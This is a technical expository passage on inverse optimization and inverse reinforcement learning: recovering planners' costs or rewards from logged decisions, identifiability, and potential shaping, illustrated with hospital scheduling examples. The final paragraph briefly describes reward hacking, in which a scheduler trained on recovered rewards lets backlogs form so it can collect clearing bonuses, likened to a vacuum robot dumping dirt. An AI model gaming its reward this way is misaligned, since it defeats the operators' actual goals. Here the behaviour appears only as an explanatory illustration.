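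The researchers tested these ideas on problems from MIPLIB, a public benchmark library, with up to 11,700 variables. With a limit of one hour per instance, Wang's original method solved 66 of 215 instances. Adding trust regions and early stopping raised this to 134, and a version that also fixed randomly chosen variables during the search solved 136. More than a third of the instances were not solved by any version. A final check still requires solving the full forward problem, which was itself very slow for many of the unsolved instances.

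Elhedhli and Okur (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, avoid most of this work by accepting costs that make the observed decision only nearly optimal. They temporarily drop the whole-number requirement and measure the gap between the observed decision and the best solution to the resulting linear program. One version of their method minimizes a weighted sum of this gap and the change to the stated costs, and another limits the gap to a fraction of the change. Both versions are linear programs and draw on interior-point methods, which solve linear programs by moving through the inside of the feasible set. They took less than half a second to solve on average. In 95% of 177 MIPLIB instances, at least one version found costs under which the observed decision was within 1% of optimal. With a tolerance of 0.001%, this fell to 68%.

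The speed results are good, but the gap is a doubtful guide to a planner's preferences. In the two-job example, the linear program can always fill the four idle hours with part of B. If A is worth more per hour, the gap is 0.8 times B's weight, so reducing the gap drives that weight towards zero. Yet running A is already optimal whenever A is worth at least as much as B. Elhedhli and Okur can add ordinary cuts afterwards to guarantee that the observed decision is optimal. On the smaller instances, this combination solved every case that the trust-region method did not solve within its time limit.

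Another approach reduces the suboptimality loss step by step, using its slope. *Gap-gradient methods for solving generalized mixed integer inverse optimization* (Smith and Boutilier, 2024) develops this approach for planners that weigh several named goals, and applies it to Iowa's congressional districts. Each goal is a cost, and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Solving the forward problem gives the best decision under the current weights. Subtracting this decision's costs from the observed decision's costs, goal by goal, gives a *subgradient*, which is the slope of the loss, or one valid slope where the loss has a kink. The method lowers the weight of any goal on which the observed decision does worse than the best one, raises the others, and adjusts the weights so that they still sum to 1.

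Ordinary subgradient methods may approach the minimum forever without reaching it. Smith and Boutilier's method occasionally solves a master problem over all the decisions found so far, then checks the answer with the forward solver. If the check fails, the method halves its step size and continues. They proved that it reaches an exact minimum in finitely many steps.

The new method reportedly cut solution time by up to 90% compared with an existing cutting-plane method. That figure comes from the tests with 128 goals, where the median time fell from 53.1 to 5.29 seconds. Across the 54 combinations of nine benchmark problems and six goal counts, the best version of the method was faster in 30. With four goals it was slower, taking 0.04 seconds against 0.03. An audit with a short list of candidate terms would therefore gain little from the new method, unless the forward problem took much longer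 to solve than the ones in these tests.

### Updating after every decision

An auditor who monitors a working scheduler receives decisions one at a time, and may not want to solve the whole inverse problem again each evening. Chan and colleagues call methods for this setting *inverse online learning*. A simple version takes one subgradient step per decision. On day t, the auditor uses the current cost vector cₜ to forecast a decision xₜ, observes the planner's actual decision x̂ₜ, and sets

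cₜ₊₁ = cₜ − η(x̂ₜ − xₜ),

where η is the step size. If necessary, the auditor then moves the result to the nearest nonnegative costs that sum to 1.

Suppose the estimated costs of postponing an inpatient and an outpatient are (0.6, 0.4). The forecast is that the hospital will postpone three outpatients, but it postpones three inpatients. With η = 0.05, the new estimate is (0.45, 0.55), which gives the correct forecast for the next identical day, so the estimate stops changing. The hospital's true costs of 20 and 30 correspond to (0.4, 0.6), but the estimate never reaches those values.

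What the method does guarantee is good forecasts, if some fixed cost vector c* makes every observed decision optimal. Let ℓₜ be the suboptimality loss on day t. Then

‖cₜ₊₁ − c*‖² ≤ ‖cₜ − c*‖² − 2ηℓₜ + η²‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖².

A large loss therefore brings the estimate closer to c*, apart from the last term, which a small η keeps small. Summing these inequalities over T days, with η proportional to 1/√T, shows that the average loss is at most a constant divided by √T, provided the feasible decisions stay within fixed limits. If the operator changes the planner's objective, no single c* fits the whole log and this guarantee fails, but a constant step size at least lets the estimate follow the change.

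### When today's decision affects tomorrow

In a Markov decision process, an action with a low immediate reward can still be good because it leads to a better state. The *value* of a state, v(s), is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards. By the *Bellman equation*, v(s) under an optimal policy equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, for whichever available action makes this sum largest.

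The inverse problem uses this equation as its test of optimality. Let π(s) be the action that the observed policy takes in state s, r(s, a) the unknown reward, and p(s′|s, a) the known probability of moving to state s′. The rewards explain the policy exactly when there are values v such that, in every state,

v(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′|s, π(s)) v(s′) for the chosen action, and

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) for every other action a.

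The chosen action must attain the maximum, and no other action may exceed it. These conditions are linear because the unknown rewards and values are multiplied only by known numbers. Chan and colleagues credit this formulation to Erkin and co-authors (2010), who used it to find the rewards closest to a prior estimate. The problem is a linear program if distance from the estimate is measured with the L1 or L∞ norm. The existence of values that meet these conditions proves that the observed policy is optimal, just as the existence of multipliers did for a single schedule.

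Suppose a day with a backlog of patients costs the hospital b, and an overtime shift costs o. Overtime permanently clears the backlog by the next morning, while normal hours leave it unchanged. The hospital uses overtime whenever there is a backlog and normal hours otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of a day without a backlog is then 0, and the value of a day with one is −b − o. Waiting one day before using overtime would give −b − 0.9(b + o). The hospital's policy is at least as good as waiting only if o is at most 9b. Overtime must also be no better than normal hours on a day without a backlog, so o cannot be negative.

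An auditor who modeled only a single day would instead infer that overtime costs zero or less, because overtime brings no benefit on the day itself. The auditor also needs the right discount factor. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same policy would imply that overtime costs no more than one day of backlog.

### The same constraints with a different tie-breaker

Ng and Russell's first method of inverse reinforcement learning uses the same conditions in a more compact form. Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write them as

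(P^π − P^a)(I − γP^π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists one reward for each state, P^π holds the transition probabilities under the observed policy, P^a holds those under action a, and I is the identity matrix. Solving the equations for the chosen actions gives the list of values v = (I − γP^π)⁻¹R. Ng and Russell's rewards depend only on the state, so today's reward is the same for every action and cancels out. The condition therefore requires only that the chosen action lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those reached by any other action.

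Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell choose among them by maximizing

Σₛ minₐ (P^π(s) − P^a(s))(I − γP^π)⁻¹R − λ‖R‖₁,

where the minimum covers all the actions the policy doesn't take in state s, and no reward may exceed a fixed limit in size. The first term is the *margin*, the chosen action's lead over its closest rival, added up over all states. The second is a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. An extra variable for each state can replace the minimum, and the absolute values can be split into positive and negative parts as in Ahuja and Orlin's method. The result is a linear program, so early inverse reinforcement learning was inverse linear programming with a new objective. Dong and Wang also point out this match with inverse optimization under the L1 and L∞ norms.

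The recovered costs can depend more on the inverse problem's objective than on the data. In the overtime example, where costs depend on actions as well as states, the chosen action leads by 0.9b − 0.1o on a day with a backlog and by o on a day without one. The total margin is 0.9(b + o). If neither cost may exceed 1, maximizing the margin sets both to 1, so overtime appears to cost the same as one day of backlog. If the operator instead states that b = 1 and o = 12, the smallest L1 correction raises b to 4/3, so overtime costs the same as nine days of backlog. Both answers are equally consistent with the hospital's policy. The weight λ on the sparsity penalty is another arbitrary choice, and any value above 0.9 would make both costs zero.

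The two kinds of answer are also biased in different ways. A smallest correction leaves the observed policy tied with an alternative, while a maximum margin makes the policy look as strongly preferred as the limits allow. Neither objective removes the ambiguities specific to sequential problems, such as potential shaping, which changes the rewards without changing optimal behaviour.

### Where the two traditions parted

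The linear program needs a value for every state and a constraint for every action in every state. A hospital that tracks four kinds of patient, with up to 20 of each waiting, has 194,481 possible queues. Inverse reinforcement learning handles problems this large by writing the reward as a weighted sum of a few *features*, such as backlog days and overtime shifts, and by approximating the values. In operations research, approximate dynamic programming solves large decision processes in a similar way, but Chan and colleagues describe inverse methods for it as unexplored.

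The linear program also needs known transition probabilities. Otherwise, the conditions contain products of unknown probabilities and unknown values, so they are no longer linear. Dong and Wang tried to infer missing probabilities, states and actions along with the rewards, while allowing for errors in the observed policy. Their problem is non-convex and includes binary variables. Solving it exactly is impractical for large state spaces, so they use a heuristic.

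An auditor rarely sees a complete policy. A log contains *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions, and gives no direct information about what the planner would do in states it never visited. But the auditor can estimate the average discounted total of each feature along the logged trajectories. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, these totals determine how well the planner does under any proposed weights, which the auditor can compare with how well another policy would do.

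Ng and Russell's third algorithm, for sampled trajectories, uses this comparison much as the cutting-plane method that Wang proposed nine years later does. It proposes reward weights, finds a policy that is optimal under them, adds that policy to a list of alternatives, and looks for weights under which the observed behaviour scores higher than every policy on the list. Reinforcement learning replaces the forward solver. It can often find a better policy if one exists, but in large problems it seldom proves that none exists, so the search may end because training failed rather than because the weights are right.

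## When do observed solutions identify the cost vector?

Every method described so far returns an objective under which the observed decisions are optimal, but many other objectives usually explain them equally well. The data *identify* an objective if unlimited, error-free observations would single it out, apart from changes that never affect a decision. Doubling every weight is one such change, so for a planner with two goals, an auditor can learn at most the ratio of the two weights.

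When the allocator divided ten hours of computing time between two departments, it chose (8, 2), which implies only that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0. The ratio w₁/w₂ could therefore be 1, 3 or 1,000, and seeing the same choice again under the same constraints would not narrow the range.

The difficulty is typical of linear objectives. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* proves that if the feasible set is bounded and the cost vector comes from a continuous probability distribution, then with probability 1 the planner has just one optimal decision, which lies at a corner. Two corners can tie only if the cost vector is perpendicular to the line between them. There are finitely many such lines, so a randomly drawn vector has no chance of being perpendicular to any of them. At a corner with no ties, every weight can change a little without changing the decision.

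A single linear problem can therefore identify the cost vector exactly only if there is a tie. An allocation of (6, 4) would have shown that w₁ = w₂, but only because (8, 2), (4, 6) and everything between them are equally good under equal weights. Exact ties may be more common in software than the theorem suggests, because programmers like round numbers and might, for example, set a penalty of 20 for two kinds of delay. But if the solver always returns corners, the auditor would not see even these ties.

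### Changing the constraints

An *instance* is one version of the forward problem, with its own constraints. Suppose the first department starts running jobs that need two processors, so each hour it receives uses two hours of the shared capacity. That department can now use at most four hours, and the second department can still use six. The constraints of instance 2 are 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, x₁ ≤ 4 and x₂ ≤ 6, and the allocator chooses (4, 2).

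The capacity limit and the first department's limit are binding, with normals (2, 1) and (1, 0). The weights must therefore have the form (2λ₁ + λ₂, λ₁) with λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0, so w₁ ≥ 2w₂ ≥ 0. This rules out the equal weights claimed by the operator, which were consistent with the original instance. Under equal weights, the allocator's choice scores only 6, while (2, 6) would have scored 8.

In instance 3, the first department's jobs need three processors and the shared capacity is twelve hours. The constraints are 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 12, x₁ ≤ 3 and x₂ ≤ 6. The allocator chooses (2, 6), giving the second department all it can use. The normals of the binding constraints are (3, 1) and (0, 1), so w₁ ≤ 3w₂.

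| Instance | Shared capacity | Choice | What the choice implies | Ratio w₁/w₂ so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10 | (8, 2) | w₁ ≥ w₂ | at least 1 |
| 2 | 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10 | (4, 2) | w₁ ≥ 2w₂ | at least 2 |
| 3 | 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 12 | (2, 6) | w₁ ≤ 3w₂ | between 2 and 3 |

Each instance has an *exchange rate*, the number of hours the second department must give up for the first to gain one. The allocator favoured the first department at a rate of 2 but not at a rate of 3, so an hour for the first department must be worth between two and three hours for the second. If the weights sum to 1, the first department's weight is between 2/3 and 3/4.

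Gupta and Zhang (2020), in *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization*, prove in general that each instance gives a cone and that the cost vectors explaining the whole log are those that lie in every cone. A new instance can only narrow this set or leave it unchanged. Instance 1 became redundant once the auditor saw instance 2, because any weights with w₁ ≥ 2w₂ ≥ 0 also satisfy w₁ ≥ w₂.

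A new instance can also contradict the earlier ones. If the allocator had favoured the second department at an exchange rate of 1.5, w₁ would be at most 1.5w₂. Only the zero vector satisfies both this condition and w₁ ≥ 2w₂ ≥ 0. The auditor would have to conclude that the log contains errors, that the constraints are wrong, or that the allocator does not consistently maximize one linear objective.

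Small errors in the log can also make the answer look far more precise than it is. Suppose a clerk records the first allocation as (7.5, 2.4) instead of (8, 2). A common approach is to find the nearest decision that some nonzero weights would make optimal. That decision is (7.55, 2.45), where only the limit on total hours binds, so the method allows only equal weights. Gupta and Zhang instead look for the nearest corner, (8, 2), which restores the full cone, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0. The theorem about unique optimal corners supports their choice, although with larger errors the nearest corner may be the wrong one.

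### Capacities and exchange rates

Some changes to the constraints are much more informative than others. Suppose the exchange rate stays at 1, and only the total hours and the departments' limits change from day to day. The normals of the binding constraints can then only be (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), apart from those of the nonnegativity constraints. However many days the auditor observes, they can learn which weight is larger and whether the weights are positive, but can't distinguish a ratio of 2 from a ratio of 1,000.

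Gupta and Zhang give an example with an objective of x₁ + 2x₂ and a capacity constraint of 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 3, where neither variable can exceed 1. The first observation shows that the second coefficient of the objective is nonnegative and at least 1.5 times the first. Raising the capacity from 3 to 4 changes which constraints bind, but this adds only that the first coefficient is nonnegative. Lowering the capacity adds nothing. They note that this limitation is common in transport networks, where an analyst can often change the capacity of a link or the demand at a node, but not the coefficients that describe how the links connect.

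The limitation holds for any number of weights. If the coefficients on the left-hand sides of the constraints never change, there are only finitely many combinations of binding constraints, and so finitely many cones. If the planner never faces a tie, its cost vector lies strictly inside each of these cones, and so does every cost vector close enough to it. Even unlimited data would therefore leave a range of possible cost vectors.

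The number of requests in a hospital's log might vary over hundreds of days while every scan takes an hour. An auditor would learn more about the weights from the day imagined earlier, on which each outpatient scan took two hours, than from all of those days together. That day would show whether the weight on delaying an outpatient is more or less than twice the weight on delaying an inpatient.

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq stated a general condition for identification in 2018. For every cost vector other than the true one, instances whose solutions distinguish the two must occur with positive probability. Babier, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation*, point out that a linear forward problem that never changes fails this condition. The normal of a binding constraint then always makes the observed solution optimal too, as (1, 1) did for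 the allocator in instance 1. Most of the methods described so far were designed to find one suitable cost vector, not to establish whether it was the only one. *Identifiability and Exact Reconstruction of the Optimal Transport Cost on Finite Spaces* (2024), a study of the costs behind least-cost shipping plans, goes too far in stating that work on inverse linear programming had not yet considered identification, given Aswani, Shen and Siddiq's condition.

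### Choosing the next instance

An auditor who can submit problems to the planner doesn't have to wait for informative days. A problem submitted to learn about the planner's objective is a *test instance*. For the allocator, the natural first test uses an exchange rate of 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3. With the constraints 2.5x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, x₁ ≤ 3 and x₂ ≤ 6, the allocator would choose (3, 2.5) if the ratio of its weights were above 2.5 and (1.6, 6) if it were below. Either result halves the range of possible ratios. Ten tests, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow it to less than 0.001, whereas ten exchange rates drawn at random between 2 and 3 would leave a range of about 0.17 on average.

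Gupta and Zhang's method handles many weights, where there is no single midpoint to test. It draws one cost vector at random from those still possible and uses it to predict which constraints would bind in each of several candidate instances. For each candidate, it finds how far the current set of cost vectors extends beyond the predicted cone. It then runs the candidate with the largest distance, since that instance should rule out the most cost vectors. The method generates candidates at random because finding the best possible instance is too hard for most problems. In their tests, using about as many candidates as unknown weights worked well.

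The first simulation modeled shoppers who spend a fixed budget on a range of products as prices change. In all three cases, the method needed fewer than 50 instances to match the accuracy that random sampling reached after 100. A second simulation covered a petrochemical site with 28 chemicals and 38 processes, where the planner's costs were unknown and the yields and demand varied. About 52 chosen instances were as useful as 100 random ones. Under random sampling, accuracy improved in steps with long flat stretches between them, because many instances didn't shrink the set of possible cost vectors.

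The savings are large, but they come from simulated planners whose constraints the researchers knew exactly. The accuracy figures measure forecasts of new decisions, not the distance between the estimated and true costs. The petrochemical result covers a single planning period. With two or three, the solver had difficulty finding good instances within its time limit.

### How many decisions a good forecast needs

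An auditor who has only a log can't choose the instances, but can still ask how well the estimated objective will predict new decisions. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, answer this for error-free data. Let d be the number of unknown weights and T the number of observed decisions. They assume that the instances are drawn independently at random from one fixed source, and that the planner always takes the single best decision. Among the weight vectors that make all T observed decisions optimal, the estimate is the one selected by a convex criterion, such as the smallest sum of squared weights.

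The error is the probability that the planner's decision on a fresh instance from the same source is not optimal under the estimate. If T is greater than 2(d + ln(1/β)), then with probability at least 1 − β the error is at most

(2/T)(d + ln(1/β)).

With five weights, 200 decisions and β = 0.05, the error is about 8%. With 1,000 decisions, it falls to 1.6%. For d weights and T decisions, the error is of order d/T, so doubling the number of weights requires roughly twice as many decisions to keep the error the same.

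The dependence on d and T follows from a symmetry argument. If the fresh decision is added to the T decisions already in the log, the combined log has T + 1 decisions. In a problem with d unknowns, at most d of these are decisions whose individual removal would change the estimate. The fresh decision can contradict the old estimate only if it is one of those d. Because all the decisions come from the same source, the fresh one is as likely as any other to be among them. The chance of a contradiction is therefore at most d/(T + 1) on average, or about 2.5% for five weights and 200 decisions.

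An estimate can meet the guarantee by excluding very few decisions. For example, the weights (1, 0) are consistent with the allocator's choices in instances 1 and 2, but they make every allocation that gives the first department its maximum optimal, so they don't predict what the second department gets. Fatemi and colleagues address this with an *incenter* estimator, which requires the observed decision to outperform every alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between the two. This moves the estimate away from the edges of the cone. For the allocator's three instances, it gives a ratio of about 2.41. With this estimator, the same bound applies to the probability that the planner's actual decision is not the only optimal one under the estimate. The result requires the set of consistent weights to have an interior, which it always does if each instance has finitely many options.

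The bound is *tight*, meaning that no method can improve on the order d/T for every planner and every source of instances. Some planners may be easier to predict, and Fatemi and colleagues leave open which extra assumptions would give faster rates and how much an auditor would gain by choosing the instances. In simulations with 15 options per instance, up to 20 weights and up to 300 observed decisions, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/T, and the incenter estimator did best.

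### Good forecasts from the wrong weights

A low error rate does not mean that the estimated weights are close to the true ones. Suppose the allocator's normal work only involves exchange rates of 1, 2 and 3. Ratios of 2.1 and 2.9 then always give the same correct forecast, because they disagree only at exchange rates between 2.1 and 2.9. A million more such decisions would strengthen the evidence that the forecasts are good, but would not help the auditor choose between the two ratios. If the operator later buys machines that make the rate 2.5, the guarantee no longer applies, because the new instances come from a different source.

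If exchange rates instead varied continuously over the whole range, a wrong ratio would eventually give a wrong forecast, so forecasts would stay good only if the estimate was close to the true ratio. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* credits Aswani and co-authors with a formal version of this distinction. An estimator can come to predict as well as possible without any identification condition, but it needs one to converge to the true parameters. In Gupta and Zhang's petrochemical simulation, ten cost vectors taken from the set that remained after 100 instances gave about equally accurate forecasts. That is reassuring for forecasting production, but the forecasts can't show which of the ten is closest to the planner's real costs.

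Recent work on *online* inverse optimization, where the learner forecasts each decision before seeing it, shows how much the two goals can differ. Error here is the *shortfall*, which is how much worse the forecast decision is than the planner's under the planner's true weights. The simple daily update described earlier keeps the average shortfall low but allows the total to grow without limit. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method whose total shortfall stays below a fixed multiple of d, however long it runs and even if an adversary picks the instances. An AI system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found the paper's main result. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) lowers the bound to 13√d when the weights and decisions are vectors of length at most 1. No method can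 improve on √d by more than a constant factor.

Yet neither method necessarily finds the weights. Cai and colleagues write that "objectives inducing the same choices are never separated by data". The method of Gupta and colleagues starts from an estimate of zero, which is within a distance of 1 of the true weights. They guarantee only that the distance is at most about 1.46 after any number of rounds, which would allow the estimate to point in the opposite direction from the true weights. An earlier method by Sakaue, the first to achieve a total of order √d, draws its recommendations at random from a list of possible decisions, without committing to an estimate of the objective.

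The total shortfall can stay finite even if wrong forecasts never stop, provided the loss from each one shrinks fast enough. Suppose the allocator's true ratio is 2.5 and the auditor's estimate is 2.4. The forecast is wrong at an exchange rate of 2.45, but each hour it wrongly gives to the second department loses only about 0.02, if an hour for that department is worth 1. A finite total shortfall is enough for a system that only needs to make recommendations nearly as good as the planner's. It is less useful to an auditor checking whether a weight exceeds a legal or contractual limit, because the instances that would settle the question may be the ones where a mistake loses the least.

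### What unlimited data leave open

Even if the auditor saw every instance the planner could face, three features of the objective could remain unknown. One is its scale. The auditor can't tell from a log whether one hospital puts more weight on delays overall than another does, only how each hospital trades one kind of delay against another.

Observed decisions also can't identify the weight on a term that is the same for every option. Fatemi and colleagues' conditions contain only the differences between the planner's decision and each alternative, so anything the options have in common cancels out. If the scanner stays switched on all day whatever the schedule, any weight on its electricity use is consistent with the planner's choices. The same is true of a term that changes from day to day but not between the schedules available on a given day, such as the number of patients who request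 scans. The auditor shouldn't conclude that the planner ignores such terms, because their weights could matter if the options changed. The weight on electricity use, for example, would start to matter if the hospital could switch the scanner off.

Ye, Amin and Özdağlar (2026), in *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization*, take all the decisions that could be optimal under some plausible cost vector and consider the directions that lead from one to another. Only the component of the cost vector along these directions affects the choice. In instance 1 of the allocator example, the only candidates under positive weights are (8, 2) and (4, 6), which differ by (4, −4), so only w₁ − w₂ matters. Adding 100 to both weights therefore does not change the choice. In instance 2, however, the same addition would turn weights of (2.5, 1) into (102.5, 101) and reverse the choice.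 Ye and colleagues prove that counting the relevant directions is NP-hard in general, so working out in advance which parts of a large planner's objective could affect a decision may be impractical.

The last ambiguity concerns terms that always vary together. Suppose every inpatient in the hospital's log is over 65 and every outpatient is younger. Costs of 20 for delaying an inpatient and 30 for delaying an outpatient then have at least two explanations. The scheduler may attach a lower cost to delaying inpatients, whatever their age, or it may give every delay a cost of 30 and subtract 10 if the patient is over 65. Both produce the same schedules for these patients, so an auditor can't tell from more days of the same kind whether the scheduler discriminates by age. A single test instance could distinguish them by making the scheduler postpone either a 70-year-old outpatient or a 40-year-old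 inpatient. It would postpone the inpatient under the first explanation and the outpatient under the second.

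## Is a reward function harder to identify than a cost vector?

An auditor cannot determine some things from logs of either single or sequential decisions, such as the scale of the objective and the weight on any term that never varies. With sequential decisions, the auditor also cannot determine when a reward arrives, because part of it can move to an earlier or later step without changing any decision. This ambiguity about timing does not by itself make inverse reinforcement learning harder than inverse optimization, where an auditor can narrow a ratio of weights by varying the constraints, because every linear program with equality constraints has the same ambiguity.

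### Moving rewards through time

Suppose a planner has two actions in its starting state. Action L gives a reward of 1 and leads to state A, while action R gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B. From A or B, the only available action gives a reward of 0 and ends the process. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the planner chooses L.

*Potential shaping* changes these rewards using a *potential* Φ, which can be any function that gives each state a number, as long as the end state gets zero. The reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ becomes

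r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let Φ(B) = 10 and let Φ be zero everywhere else:

| | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing L | 1 | 1 |
| Choosing R | 0 | 9 |
| Leaving A | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving B | 0 | −10 |
| Total for L | 1 | 1 |
| Total for R | 0 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |

The shaped rewards look very different, but L still beats R by 1. Shaping adds 9 to the planner's reward on its way into B and subtracts 10 one step later, which is worth 9 at a discount factor of 0.9. Along any trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which the planner can't influence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) credits Ng and co-authors (1999) with discovering that shaping always preserves the optimal policies.

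Shaping can give an auditor a very different account of a planner's objective. In the overtime example, suppose a day with a backlog costs the hospital 1 and an overtime shift costs 0.5. A potential of −10 for the backlog state turns these into rewards under which a backlog costs nothing, but an overtime shift that clears one earns a bonus of 8.5. The hospital's policy of using overtime whenever there is a backlog is optimal under both sets of rewards, so an auditor can't tell from the log whether the scheduler's objective penalizes backlogs or rewards clearing them.

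### The same ambiguity in a linear program

A decision process is also a linear program, whose variables are *visit frequencies*. For each state s and action a, let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times the planner takes a in s, where a visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ. The planner's expected total reward is then the sum of r(s, a)μ(s, a), which is linear in μ. The frequencies can't be negative, and in every state they must satisfy a *flow-balance equation*:

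Σₐ μ(s, a) − γ Σ p(s|s′, a′) μ(s′, a′) = ν(s),

where ν(s) is the probability that the process starts in s, and the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The equation requires the visits to a state to equal the discounted arrivals from other steps plus the starts there. Any frequencies that meet these conditions come from some policy.

The example has four variables, one each for choosing L, choosing R, leaving A and leaving B. The planner maximizes μ_L subject to

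μ_L + μ_R = 1, μ_A − 0.9μ_L = 0, and μ_B − 0.9μ_R = 0.

Multiplying the equation for B by −10 gives 9μ_R − 10μ_B = 0. Adding this to the objective doesn't change its value, but the objective is now written as μ_L + 9μ_R − 10μ_B, whose coefficients are the shaped rewards in the table. In general, adding −Φ(s) times each state's equation changes the coefficient of μ(s, a) by γ Σ p(s′|s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is potential shaping, and it changes the total reward by the same constant for every policy.

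The same thing happens in a single decision. Adding 100 to both of the allocator's weights did not change its choice when it had to divide exactly ten hours. Similarly, in a shipping problem where each warehouse must send out a fixed quantity, adding 5 to the cost of every route out of one warehouse does not change the optimal plan.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the complete set of rewards that explain a policy. For a planner that optimizes exactly, it consists of every combination of the flow-balance coefficients, with multipliers of either sign, plus the cone of the binding inequality constraints. This is the inverse-feasible set of a linear program with equality constraints. In the example, the planner never chooses R or leaves B, so the constraints μ_R ≥ 0 and μ_B ≥ 0 are binding.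 The rewards that explain its choice are those with

r_L + 0.9r_A ≥ r_R + 0.9r_B.

The policy therefore gives the auditor one inequality about four unknown rewards. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) uses nearly the same name, "inverse feasibility set", for continuous problems.

Equality constraints also make trivial answers harder to exclude. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require rewards to be nonnegative and to sum to 1, which rules out the zero vector. A reward that is the same for every state and action still meets both requirements, and it makes all policies equally good. If a normalization allows negative rewards, a shaped version of zero, such as 9 for choosing R and −10 for leaving B, can also pass and has the same effect. An auditor should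 therefore check that at least one other policy does worse than the observed one under the recovered reward.

The two fields thus differ only in the problems they typically study. A decision process has a flow-balance equation for every state, so the potential has one free number per state, or 194,481 for the hospital with four kinds of patient. The allocation and scheduling problems in inverse optimization often have a few unknown weights and mostly inequality constraints.

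### What random choices reveal

Most identification theorems in inverse reinforcement learning assume that the planner chooses actions at random but favours better ones. In the standard model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ, which the auditor is assumed to know, controls how random the choices are. This policy is optimal for a planner that receives a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of randomness.

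If the model is right, the auditor can calculate how much better one action is than another from how often the planner chooses each. Suppose λ = 1 and the planner chooses L 73% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so r_L + 0.9r_A exceeds r_R + 0.9r_B by about 1. This gives the auditor an equation instead of an inequality, and the equation also fixes the scale of the rewards relative to λ.

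Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that shaping is then the only ambiguity left. For any choice of state values v, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy π:

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a)v(s′).

The auditor can observe π but not v. With n states and k actions per state, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy provides n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so n unknowns remain. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards on events that never occur are also undetermined. Economists reached a similar conclusion earlier in their version of the problem, *dynamic discrete choice*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces that conclusion to Magnac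 and Thesmar (2002).

A normalization can pick one reward from this set, but it doesn't guarantee that this reward is the true one, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes clear. The simplest choice sets every state value to zero, which leaves r = λ ln π. This reward fits any policy perfectly because it only restates the policy. Cao and colleagues note that a popular family of methods implicitly assumes constant state values, and so treats the planner as if it cared only about the present.

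Binding limits on behaviour can turn the equations back into inequalities, like those the allocator's limits yielded. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state, two actions and rewards of 0 and 2. With λ = 1, the planner would take the better action 88% of the time, but a safety rule caps it at 75%. An auditor who ignores the rule would conclude that the better action is worth about 1.1 more, since ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1. An auditor who knows the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1.

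### When the dynamics change

Whether shaping matters depends on how the auditor will use the reward. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity that each kind of data leaves with the ambiguity that is acceptable for each use. If the auditor wants to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, shaping is harmless, and so is the wider ambiguity left by observing an exact optimizer, but both can cause errors if the environment changes.

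Suppose R now leads to A instead of B. Under the original rewards, L still gives a reward of 1 and R gives 0, so the planner keeps choosing L. But an auditor who recovered the shaped rewards, and recorded them by state and action, would expect R to give 9. Because the planner no longer passes through B, it never loses the 10 that offset this reward. The auditor would therefore predict R instead of L, although both sets of rewards explained the original behaviour perfectly.

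Shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics, provided the auditor recalculates the shaping term for the new destination. The correct shaped reward for R would now be 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. But the auditor needs to know the potential to recalculate the term, and can't tell from the data which part of a recovered reward comes from the potential.

The consequences are worse in the hospital. Suppose demand rises until only overtime on a clear day can prevent a backlog the next morning. Starting from a clear day, the best policy under the original costs is to use overtime every day, at a discounted total cost of 5. Letting a backlog form and clearing it every second day would cost about 7.1. But under the shaped rewards, that alternating policy earns about 40, because each cleared backlog brings a bonus of 8.5. A new scheduler trained on the recovered rewards would let backlogs form to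 clear them, much as the vacuum robot dumped dirt.

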